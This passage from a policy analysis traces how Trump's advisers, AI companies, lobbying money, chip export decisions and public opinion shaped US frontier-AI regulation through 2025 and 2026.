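The Treasury and Commerce had no guaranteed place in writing the plan. By June 2026 the Treasury was leading two of the nine tasks in the order on frontier models, a reasonable indication of how far influence had shifted.

The same three officials also reviewed everything agencies had done under Biden's order to find actions that obstructed the new policy. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or cancel those actions where the law allowed. Trump did not close the AI Safety Institute, and his order has no instructions on testing models.

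Vance explained the new position to other governments on 11 February 2025, at an AI summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

The most powerful argument was competition with China. On the day Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. A week later, the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day as investors sold its shares. The team argued that if Chinese labs were that close, the United States could lose its lead by delaying a few months for safety reviews, and the world would build on Chinese models. Critics replied that advanced chips were a bigger American advantage than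 light regulation, and Sacks favoured selling more of them to China. Bose reports for Reuters that he oversaw a loosening of Biden's limits on chip shipments. Sacks answered that China would remain dependent on American technology if it could buy it, and would otherwise build its own.

The team also suspected that large companies wanted regulation because it would hurt smaller ones. Vance told the Paris summit that governments should ask who benefits when an established company requests safety rules. Compliance costs often do fall hardest on small firms, which have fewer lawyers. But the argument is weak against the reporting duty in Biden's order, which applied only above a computing threshold that no start-up could afford to reach.

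The team used Europe as its example of what to avoid. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and to assess the risks of the most capable ones. Vance complained that European privacy law already cost small firms too much. The critics gained some support in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the act. The proposal showed that the rules were hard to apply on schedule, but not that testing the most dangerous models was a mistake.

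In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. However, the staff kept much of their work. Lutnick kept the institute's voluntary agreements with companies and told it to test for demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

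The AI Action Plan followed on 23 July. Sacks and Krishnan produced it, according to Fortune (2025), and Dean Ball, a policy researcher who had joined Kratsios's office that spring, did much of the drafting. Vance told the launch audience that if the country regulated itself to death, "we should blame our own leaders". Most of the plan's ninety or so recommendations were about removing rules, building data centres and exporting American technology. But its authors also wanted the government to:

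- evaluate frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers and with CAISI in the lead;
- test Chinese models for hidden weaknesses and for censorship;
- set up a centre where companies and agencies could share information about AI-related cyber threats;
- require institutions with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers;
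- pay for research into how models work and how people can control them.

The evaluations were voluntary (step 2 on the four-step scale), while the DNA rule was a condition on federal money (step 3). Officials who proposed early access to frontier models in 2026 were therefore expanding something Trump's advisers had already recommended. Ball went further after leaving the government. In an article quoted by The Week, he and Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, called for mandatory audits of developers' safety claims.

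By George's standard, the 2025 process was fast but narrow. The White House collected more than 10,000 public comments on the plan, but none of the plan's lead authors had the job of arguing for stricter rules. Opposition formed outside the team, including among Trump's supporters. *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (Mitchell, 2026) described several coalitions on the right competing for the president's attention in January 2026. The title quotes Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist.

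### Sacks leaves and keeps his access

Sacks announced on 26 March 2026 that he had reached the 130-day limit for special government employees, which counts only days worked within any 12-month period. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an administration official confirmed his term was over. Some later accounts are unclear about when he left. For instance, Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) still calls him the White House AI adviser in May.

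The day limit was real, and nobody has produced evidence that it was a pretext for removing him. The Verge did write that the White House had pushed him out, and he had caused some friction earlier in March by publicly urging the administration to "declare victory and get out" of its war with Iran.

Sacks stayed on as co-chair of PCAST, alongside Kratsios. The council advises the president but has no authority over departments. *David Sacks is done as AI czar* (2026) predicted that he would be much further from the centre of power. Within two months he had persuaded Trump to cancel an executive order that the chief of staff and the Treasury secretary supported.

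He could do that because Trump still took his calls. He also had an ally on the staff. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) named Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as the person carrying on his and Krishnan's work, while Krishnan prepared to leave at the end of June. In September Sacks spoke to G20 ministers by video as an outside adviser and said he opposed a new regulator because "a thicket of laws" already covered AI. Sacks kept most of his influence without the title, but he no longer did the job's daily work, such as sitting in meetings and commenting on drafts, which may be why his intervention in May came so late.

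Sacks's departure alone cannot explain the administration's turn towards oversight that spring. The Verge also cited new regulation abroad and Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking abilities alarmed national security officials. Mythos appeared and Sacks left within weeks of each other, so no one can say how Trump would have reacted to the model if Sacks had stayed.

### The factions of 2026

The Wall Street Journal has the fullest account of the division, available in Hindustan Times as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). The Journal reported that senior officials had met almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails. According to Raw Story's summary, officials held urgent calls around the clock for days after Anthropic previewed Mythos, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared that hackers with AI could destabilise the banking system. Sacks talked Trump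 out of the planned order in May, which surprised and angered Bessent and Susie Wiles, then chief of staff. The two later pressed Trump to sign a reduced version.

WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation* reports that the most disputed section of the abandoned order was a voluntary framework for early access. Raw Story says the order would have subjected models to extended government review, which sounds compulsory. On WIRED's account, the factions were therefore fighting over a step 2 measure, and none of the leading figures is on record asking for a general licensing system.

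Wiles, who had not usually dealt with AI, became involved in April, when she and Bessent met Amodei during Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon. An adviser to Trump told Axios that the dispute "got elevated to Susie" because everyone was complaining (*Scoop*, 2026). In May, she wrote on X that the administration was not in the business of "picking winners and losers" (Bloomberg, *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race*, 2026). The phrase suited a president who disliked regulation, because it presented oversight as fairness between companies.

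The table combines the Journal's account with reports from Axios, Politico and The Atlantic. The Atlantic's findings appear in Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026).

| Adviser | Reported position in 2026 | Main source of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Bessent, Treasury secretary | Some oversight, mainly to protect the financial system | The trust of banks and other companies; the Treasury's tasks under the June order |
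| Susie Wiles, chief of staff until 9 November | Some oversight, through voluntary review | Control of people and papers reaching Trump |
| Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | Wants Washington to stay out of the way | Export controls and CAISI |
| Michael Kratsios, science adviser | "Flexible policy frameworks" | Advice, without regulatory powers |
| Pete Hegseth, defense secretary | Strict controls against misuse by adversaries; hostile to Anthropic | Military contracts |
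| Emil Michael, Pentagon technology chief | Accounts differ | A seat on the AI task force |
| David Sacks, outside adviser | No new regulator | Direct access to Trump |

It is unclear where Michael stands. In May, Nerozzi and Cai's *Internal factions in Trump administration clash over AI policy direction* grouped him with Hegseth among the "AI hawks", who feared that China would exploit American models and wanted strict controls. It put Wiles and Bessent in the middle. In October, Curi put Michael alongside Sacks as wary of new rules that might slow development or reduce competition. He may have changed his mind, but the two reports are compatible, since an official can want tight security around American models and still oppose safety rules that delay them.

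Lutnick's case shows more clearly that officials' opinions may not predict what they do. He reportedly wanted the government to stay out of the industry's way, but he signed the June letter that took two of Anthropic's models offline. He had a legal power that the other officials lacked, and an emergency gave him an occasion to use it. Axios found that the letter restored his standing in the White House, where colleagues had complained about his television interviews and his grasp of his department's jurisdiction.

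Some of the conflict was over who controlled policy. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, reported that Commerce and Kratsios's office were competing to run AI policy, and one source dismissed Kratsios's office as a shop of "thinkers". At the G20 meeting in September, Kratsios organised the first day around video appearances by Elon Musk and others, and Lutnick made it known that his own guests had come in person. The White House called the report of a rift "fake news". In a similar quarrel over cybersecurity, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent's allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

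This was close to Johnson's competitive system, with the expected feuds and leaks. Roosevelt made competition useful by setting his aides against each other on purpose and questioning them himself, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that Trump did the same on AI. The process also lacked George's neutral manager. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* calls Wiles the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler", who coordinated the departments for eight months, but she had taken a side in the argument she was managing. Trump apparently heard Sacks's serious objection in full only after the staff had finished the order and invited the guests, which is the kind of failure George's theory predicts.

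In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating the factions. Republicans lost control of Congress in the November elections. Days later, Trump announced that Stephen Miller would replace Wiles as chief of staff from 9 November (Whisnant, 2026, *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*). Wiles moved to Trump's political operation. Political Wire's *Inside Stephen Miller’s First Week as Trump’s Chief of Staff* (2026), quoting CNN, says that Miller moved quickly to consolidate control and planned to overhaul White House procedures.

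Cairncross left ten days after Miller took over. *Scoop* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) cites sources who said the exit was amicable and that he wanted Trump to have time to get a successor confirmed before Democrats took over the Senate. *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) cites reports that Miller pushed for his exit and questioned Cairncross's credentials. *Top White House Cybersecurity Official Steps Down* (Cameron and Volz, 2026) adds that colleagues saw him as close to Wiles, and that he had seemed increasingly sidelined since Clayton's appointment. His head of policy, Thomas Lind, had already left and joined OpenAI in October, so the White House also lost technical knowledge.

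PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on 8 November that officials at CAISI, the government's AI model tester (by then renamed again to include the words "super intelligence"), had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Direct reports could bring technical evidence to the president's staff sooner, but they could also let political aides influence findings before other departments see them. George wanted a manager to prevent this kind of control over facts.

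### The last voice or a settled preference

People who have watched Trump for years often say that he agrees with whoever spoke to him last. Others think his main preferences are fixed, and that advisers succeed only when they recommend something he already wants.

Both claims have support from his first term. In January 2018, at a televised meeting on immigration, Trump agreed with Senator Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat, that Congress should first pass a bill protecting people who had come to the country illegally as children. Kevin McCarthy, a Republican leader, corrected him, and Trump changed his answer within minutes. On trade, his advisers delayed the policy without changing his mind. Trump had complained about foreign competition since the 1980s. Cohn and others held off broad tariffs for a year, but Trump imposed them on steel and aluminium in March 2018, and Cohn resigned.

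On AI, Trump looks much more consistent than the first claim suggests. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) observed in December 2025 that he had changed position on many issues but not on his alliance with AI companies. Nine months later, Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, summed up his doctrine as "build faster, regulate less, beat China". Wiles, Bessent and others had by then spent months discussing safeguards, yet on 14 September Trump posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. This suggests that he does not simply repeat his staff's latest advice, although the reports do not show how many of those discussions he attended.

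Both views predict the cancellation, because Sacks spoke last on 21 May and was recommending less regulation to a president who already favoured it. The June order is therefore a better test. If the last adviser to speak always won, Wiles and Bessent could have recovered the whole of the original order by returning to Trump after Sacks. They came back with a scaled-back version. They may never have asked for more, but if so, they had probably judged in advance what he would accept.

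The June export controls are harder to explain if Trump has a settled preference for leaving companies alone. He evidently did not object to them, since a senior official praised Lutnick for "fixing a problem" and Lutnick stood beside Trump at a press conference days later. Perhaps Trump objects to regulating the whole industry far more than to giving orders to one company, especially one his administration was already fighting in court. Commerce could also send the letter on its own authority, so Lutnick may have needed Trump only to consent, not to change his mind.

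What happened after Wiles left also suggests that the policy did not depend on her access to Trump. The task force and the companies agreed on the September accord's deadlines on 3 December, less than four weeks after Miller took over. This is only modest evidence, because Bessent was still in office and Clayton's group already had its instructions.

Trump's settled preference explains how far he has gone on AI regulation, while his advisers' influence explains when he acted and what he signed. Between his return to office and early December 2026, no adviser persuaded him to impose a general binding rule on frontier models. But a phone call could stop a voluntary measure, and two determined officials could revive part of it within two weeks.

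Sacks and his opponents also disagree about whether slowing AI development requires a common rule, and Trump's preference does not settle the question. In September Amodei and the heads of other leading labs called for a slower pace of development. Sacks replied that any lab that thought the frontier was moving too fast could slow down by itself, without using Washington to hold back its competitors. But a lab that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to a rival that does not, and the danger remains. Whether Trump sees a common rule as a solution to this problem or as a trick by large companies depends heavily on whom he trusts to explain it.

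A settled preference can also change. Trump criticized digital currencies during his first term, but he campaigned in 2024 as their champion, with support from investors who had money in them.

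## How companies reach the president

AI companies compete with advisers for the president's trust, and the largest can often approach him directly. Their executives phone him, promise investment and give money. AI companies also exchange staff with the government, file formal comments and hold technical information that officials lack.

### Six channels

The fastest way for a company to reach the president is a call or a meeting. In October 2025 Trump cancelled a planned surge of federal agents into San Francisco. He wrote on Truth Social that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, had called him about the city. Presidents seldom name the callers who changed their minds. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, credits similar pressure with stopping the signing of that order in May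 2026.

Professional lobbyists have to disclose their clients and fees, but an executive who phones the president now and then does not have to register as a lobbyist. Official lobbying figures therefore omit this kind of direct contact, which may be the industry's most effective channel.

Investment pledges give the president something to announce. On Trump's second day back in office, OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank promised at the White House to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. At a dinner there in September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta promised at least $600 billion by 2028, and a microphone later caught him telling Trump he had not been sure which number Trump wanted. A pledge does not bind the company, and it can include money the company was going to spend anyway.

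Companies also give money to causes the president cares about. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration. According to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft pledged money for the new White House ballroom, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's political committee. These gifts probably help donors be heard, but connecting a gift to a particular decision is much harder.

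Hiring people from industry can affect a policy before any lobbyist sees a draft. Trump's AI team included the investors Sacks and Krishnan, as well as Kratsios, who worked between Trump's two terms at Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. White House lawyers gave Sacks a waiver from the rule that stops officials from working on matters that affect their own investments. The government has good reason to recruit from the AI industry, since few people outside it know how to build a frontier model, but these recruits also bring the industry's assumptions and their friendships there.

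Formal comments are the most open channel. When the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would shield companies from state AI laws. Anthropic asked the government to test models for national security risks and tighten controls on chip exports. The plan included voluntary testing and a threat to withhold some federal money from states with burdensome AI rules. Each company got something it had asked for, but that does not prove that either influenced the plan, because Trump's advisers may have already wanted both measures.

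Finally, companies know things that officials need to know. At first, only the developer can say what an unreleased model can do, and Nvidia knows more than the Commerce Department about who buys its chips. This gives companies influence even when they are honest, and officials may find out too late that a company was wrong. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's chips to China. That December, federal prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had smuggled, or tried to smuggle, at least $160 million worth of the chips. The government can rely less on companies by employing its own experts, as it does at CAISI. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), thought the Trump administration had hired too few experts because it had dismissed the risks.

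### What the companies spend

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

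Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

A company's lobbying budget is a poor guide to whether it gets the policy it wants. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and Nvidia $1.25 million (The Next Web, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026). Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, among other subjects, and met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). That June, Commerce used export controls against Anthropic's two newest models.

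The industry has put far more into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a report from a group that wants stricter limits on political money, counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 midterms. Much of the money went to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them.

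Two networks of super PACs oppose each other on AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light regulation under a single national law that overrides state laws. Its main donors are the Brockmans and the founders of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

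Much of this money had little visible effect. The networks' most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, a Republican Senate candidate lost in November despite more than $4 million from AI groups (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, gives a slightly lower total than Stan). A week before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

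Spending on congressional races affects a president only indirectly, by changing what lawmakers are willing to pass or resist. Gifts to the president's own committee influence the president more directly, but that influence can fade quickly if the president's priorities change.

### What research finds about lobbying

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, follows a random sample of 98 issues on which groups lobbied in Washington between 1999 and 2002. It draws on interviews with more than 300 lobbyists and officials and on data about each group's money, staff and allies. After four years, policy had not changed on about 60% of the issues. The side with more money won only slightly more often than it would have by chance.

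Money predicted outcomes poorly for two reasons. Each side of an issue usually included both rich and poor groups, so the two sides often had similar resources. Existing policy already reflected earlier political victories, and its defenders only had to block change at one of many stages. When policy did change, the changes tended to be large.

Business does better in the details of regulation. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) compared what nearly 1,700 public comments asked for with how agencies changed more than 30 rules between proposal and final version, from 1994 to 2001. Business commenters sent over half of the comments. Agencies tended to change rules in the direction business wanted, but did not appear to do the same for other groups.

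The White House review of rules has a similar slant. Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee, in *Influence and the Administrative Process* (2015), examined more than 1,500 regulations that agencies had sent to the Office of Management and Budget. Rules were more likely to change during the review if outside groups had lobbied the office. This held when only businesses had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had.

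These results are correlations. Businesses may lobby on rules that officials already expect to revise, and their comments may contain better information about costs. Neither rulemaking study covers decisions a president makes personally. Still, together with Baumgartner's findings, the two studies suggest that companies can adjust a policy more easily than they can create or eliminate one.

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, argues that lobbyists mainly help politicians who already agree with them, by supplying research, drafts and political advice. The theory is about Congress, but it fits Nvidia's relationship with Sacks, who already believed that the world should run on American chips.

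### Seven decisions on chips

American policy on exports of advanced AI chips changed direction repeatedly between April 2025 and November 2026:

| Date | Decision | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Commerce requires a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Commerce stops enforcing Biden's diffusion rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Trump's officials promise licences for the H20 | Looser |
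| November 2025 | Commerce suspends a rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the more powerful H200 to China | Looser |
| May 2026 | Commerce says Chinese companies need licences abroad as well | Tighter |
| November 2026 | Commerce restricts remote access to chips in foreign data centres | Tighter |

**The H20 restriction.** Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to fall just below Biden's limits on sales to China, and Trump's officials planned to restrict it too. Early in April 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went to a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where a seat reportedly cost $1 million. NPR reported on 9 April that the White House had dropped the plan after Huang promised new investment, but that same day officials told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China. On 14 April the company announced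 that it would build up to $500 billion of AI equipment in the United States. The next day it disclosed the restriction, which it expected to cost $5.5 billion.

Biden's Commerce Department published the diffusion rule a week before he left office. The rule let companies sell chips freely to 18 close allies, capped sales to most other countries, and allowed almost none to China and other adversaries. Nvidia attacked it as misguided. Anthropic thought the caps would make smuggling harder and supported the rule with some changes. Sacks sided with Nvidia, arguing that the caps would push friendly countries towards Chinese suppliers.

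On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day with Huang and other executives. Nvidia announced a large sale to a Saudi state-backed company, and the Saudi government promised to invest $600 billion in the United States. The caps would have hindered such sales, so the deals gave Trump a good reason to drop them. But he and Sacks already disliked Biden's rule, so Huang may have needed only to encourage them.

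**The H20 reversal.** Huang continued to argue that the April restriction had handed the Chinese market to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and other former officials replied that the H20 would strengthen China's military and its AI industry. Huang met Trump on 10 July, and four days later Nvidia said the government had promised it licences. In August Trump said Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from Chinese H20 sales, and that he had first asked for 20%. Lawyers objected that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

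This is the best evidence here of a company's influence, because the decision came soon after a meeting and Trump himself described the bargaining. Axios (2025) noted that month that Nvidia was winning in Washington while spending less than other technology giants. But Lutnick said the licences were part of a deal to get rare-earth magnets from China. Both accounts may be true, with Huang supplying the argument and the trade talks making it useful. Nvidia gained little, since Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip.

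In September 2025, the Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to companies at least half-owned by firms already on it. In November, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, it suspended the extension for a year, and China suspended new limits on rare earth exports, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. No AI company seems to have been central to the US decision, so trade talks can evidently loosen export controls without pressure from Nvidia.

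Trump discussed chips with Huang again in early December. On 8 December, he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. By one estimate, the H200 was about six times as powerful as the H20. Sacks repeated his argument about dependence on American technology, while critics in both parties said Trump was selling China the computing power it lacked most.

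Nvidia did not get everything it wanted, because Trump kept Blackwell, its newest generation of chips, off the Chinese market. Under the rule that followed in January, officials would consider export applications case by case instead of presuming refusal, and an outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips (Baker McKenzie). A company could send China no more than half as many of a given chip as it sold to American users, according to the Federal Register (2026). Because the chips had to enter the country for testing, the government could charge a 25% tariff on them and so get around the ban on export taxes.

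When Commerce dropped the diffusion rule, it left a gap that may have let Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence (Quartz, 2026). On 31 May 2026, Commerce issued guidance saying that these subsidiaries did need a licence, and that the requirement dated from 2023 and had never lapsed. Nobody has established how many chips they bought without one in the meantime (NTD, *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*).

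Chinese companies could still rent computing power from foreign data centres. McQue reports suspicions that the Singapore company Megaspeed had sold such access (*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. They also need a licence to send them to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the sale (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The exception helps American cloud companies, but there is no public evidence that they asked for it.

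Huang, Nvidia's best lobbyist, had resigned from the company on 12 November, four days before Commerce filed the rule. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) says that he left after revelations of an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, and that his exit had increased concern about Chinese access to Nvidia's chips. His departure probably affected, at most, when the rule came out. Officials could hardly have written the rule in four days, since it amends ten parts of the export regulations, and the law firm Wiley called it "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The House had voted 369 to 22 in January to close the same gap, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, and Democrats who were about to take over Congress were already investigating Nvidia's sales to China (MLex, *US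 scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*).

Commerce's export-control office announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Agencies rarely attribute their own rules to other bodies so openly, which suggests that the decision had moved away from Lutnick's department. Meanwhile, Combs (2026) reported in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* that Trump had said a push for Huang to return "isn't a bad idea". Ten days later, Radar Digital's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang after Trump intervention* (2026) reported that Huang was back in charge. Trump's continued goodwill towards Huang had not stopped administration officials from restricting Nvidia's customers.

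Export controls changed seven times in under two years, whereas most policies in Baumgartner's sample did not change in four. Opponents can block a bill at many stages in Congress, but export controls have few such stages, so a company executive with access to the president can win a change quickly. The executive can lose it just as quickly, because little prevents a reversal when a trade negotiation, a scandal or another department gives the president a reason for one.

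### A divided industry

Nvidia's victories worried other AI companies. In late 2025 Microsoft and Amazon backed a bill that would have made chip makers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. In January 2026, Amodei of Anthropic compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Each side's view of national security matches its commercial interest, because chip makers profit from every additional buyer while AI labs prefer fewer competitors for scarce chips.

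The labs also disagree about domestic rules. In September 2026, OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks on an AI bill in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, some Democrats and safety groups feared that the resulting bill would let the industry regulate itself, as Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*.

A divided industry gives a president more freedom, because some large company will support whatever he decides and supply arguments for it. He also has less reason to fear the industry as a whole, and by the summer of 2026 it was mostly the industry that feared the White House. After the June export controls on Anthropic and the restricted release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, a trade association told Politico that there was a "real need for a formal process". But according to PYMNTS, industry representatives were wary of pressing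 the White House for answers in case it responded with more controls.

### Chief executives ask for rules

On 1 September 2026, American officials urged the G20 governments to avoid new AI rules. Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026) reported that this largely matched what the biggest AI companies wanted, which was less regulation or a chance to shape it. Over the weekend of 12 September, several of the industry's chief executives called for federal rules.

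Leaders in Washington were unenthusiastic. House Speaker Mike Johnson said he preferred a "partnership" with the companies. Trump's "hoax" post followed on 14 September, and the next day PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither he nor Congress was in a hurry to regulate. This response fits Baumgartner's findings better than the idea that companies simply get the policy they pay for, since the executives were now the ones trying to change existing policy. They had also spent two years helping opponents of regulation gain power. By the end of the month, six companies had settled for the non-binding September accord.

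One explanation for the appeal is that the executives were sincere. Several had signed a public statement in May 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, when their companies were much smaller and no regulation was close. Such warnings rarely attract customers. A lab that believes in the danger also has a good reason to prefer a government rule to a private pact, because an agreement among competitors to slow down could break antitrust law.

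The other explanation is commercial advantage. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. Vance had said in Paris that he suspected AI companies of this. Companies have also supported rules that they could comply with more easily than their rivals, as DuPont did with limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

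OpenAI's record partly supports the sceptics. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a licensing agency for powerful models in 2023, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Brockman was meanwhile paying for a campaign to override state laws. This suggests that OpenAI wants a single set of national rules, preferably mild ones. Anthropic also has critics, who suggest that the policies it promotes would benefit its own business, according to Citation Needed, a tracker of political spending by technology companies.

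In the summer of 2026, AI companies gained another motive for seeking regulation, one that had little to do with safety or small competitors. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) describes how executives who had supported deregulation asked for a formal framework after the government's sudden interventions in June. A lab that could lose its newest product overnight might be better off under even a strict rule, if it included a deadline and a right of appeal.

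One person can hold several of these motives at once, so the details of a proposal are better evidence of motive than the speech that introduces it. The charge that a company wants to shut out small rivals is weak when the rule it supports covers only the most expensive training runs, as Biden's reporting duty did. The charge is much stronger when the company supports a licence that every developer needs, a standards body run by the largest companies, or a federal law that cancels state rules and puts little in their place. Amodei's June proposal to let the government block dangerous models is fairly good evidence that he is sincere, because his company's models would have been among the first it covered.

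## Pressure from voters, party allies and the states

Few voters have direct access to Trump, and the Constitution bars him from being elected a third time, so those who want AI regulation have to influence him through other politicians. If they vote against his party in a congressional election, he may find it harder to pass bills, get nominees confirmed and avoid investigations. Activists and broadcasters can tell his supporters that he has taken the wrong side, and state legislators can pass the rules he does not want. Vance and anyone else who hopes to succeed him also have to think about the next presidential election.

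In *The Conditional Nature of Presidential Responsiveness to Public Opinion* (2004), the political scientists Brandice Canes-Wrone and Kenneth Shotts compared the budgets that presidents proposed with public opinion on the same subjects. They found that presidents were more responsive on issues that people knew from everyday life. That difference mattered a great deal in 2026, since nearly everyone pays for electricity but hardly anyone outside the industry sees a frontier model before its release.

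### What the polls found

In 2026 polls, majorities in both parties wanted more regulation of AI. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that 40% of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% thought it very urgent. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of respondents said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. The share was 53% among Republicans and 77% among Democrats, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*.

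Other surveys covered particular rules. The table shows results from Fox News (2026), Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), and two advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and AIPI (2026). AIPI's results by party come from the Star-Telegram.

| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 15–18 May, 1,002 registered voters | Should protecting the public interest come before promoting innovation? | Yes: 83% of Democrats, 82% of independents, 77% of Republicans |
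| Americans for Responsible Innovation | May, about 750 Republican voters | Mandatory testing, voluntary testing, or release "without any mandatory or voluntary safety or security testing standards"? | Mandatory 71%, voluntary 17%, neither 12% |
| AIPI | 10–11 June, 1,007 likely voters | Support for a "formal review process" before wide release | 76% of Democrats, 64% of Republicans, 63% of independents |
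| Verasight | 18–19 June, 1,690 adults | Should companies have to "publicly disclose the results of safety testing for their most powerful AI systems"? | 89% in favour |

Verasight also found that 80% of adults would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. In May, the Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group, found that 87% of Republican voters favoured a power to block models that threaten national security, Kahn reported.

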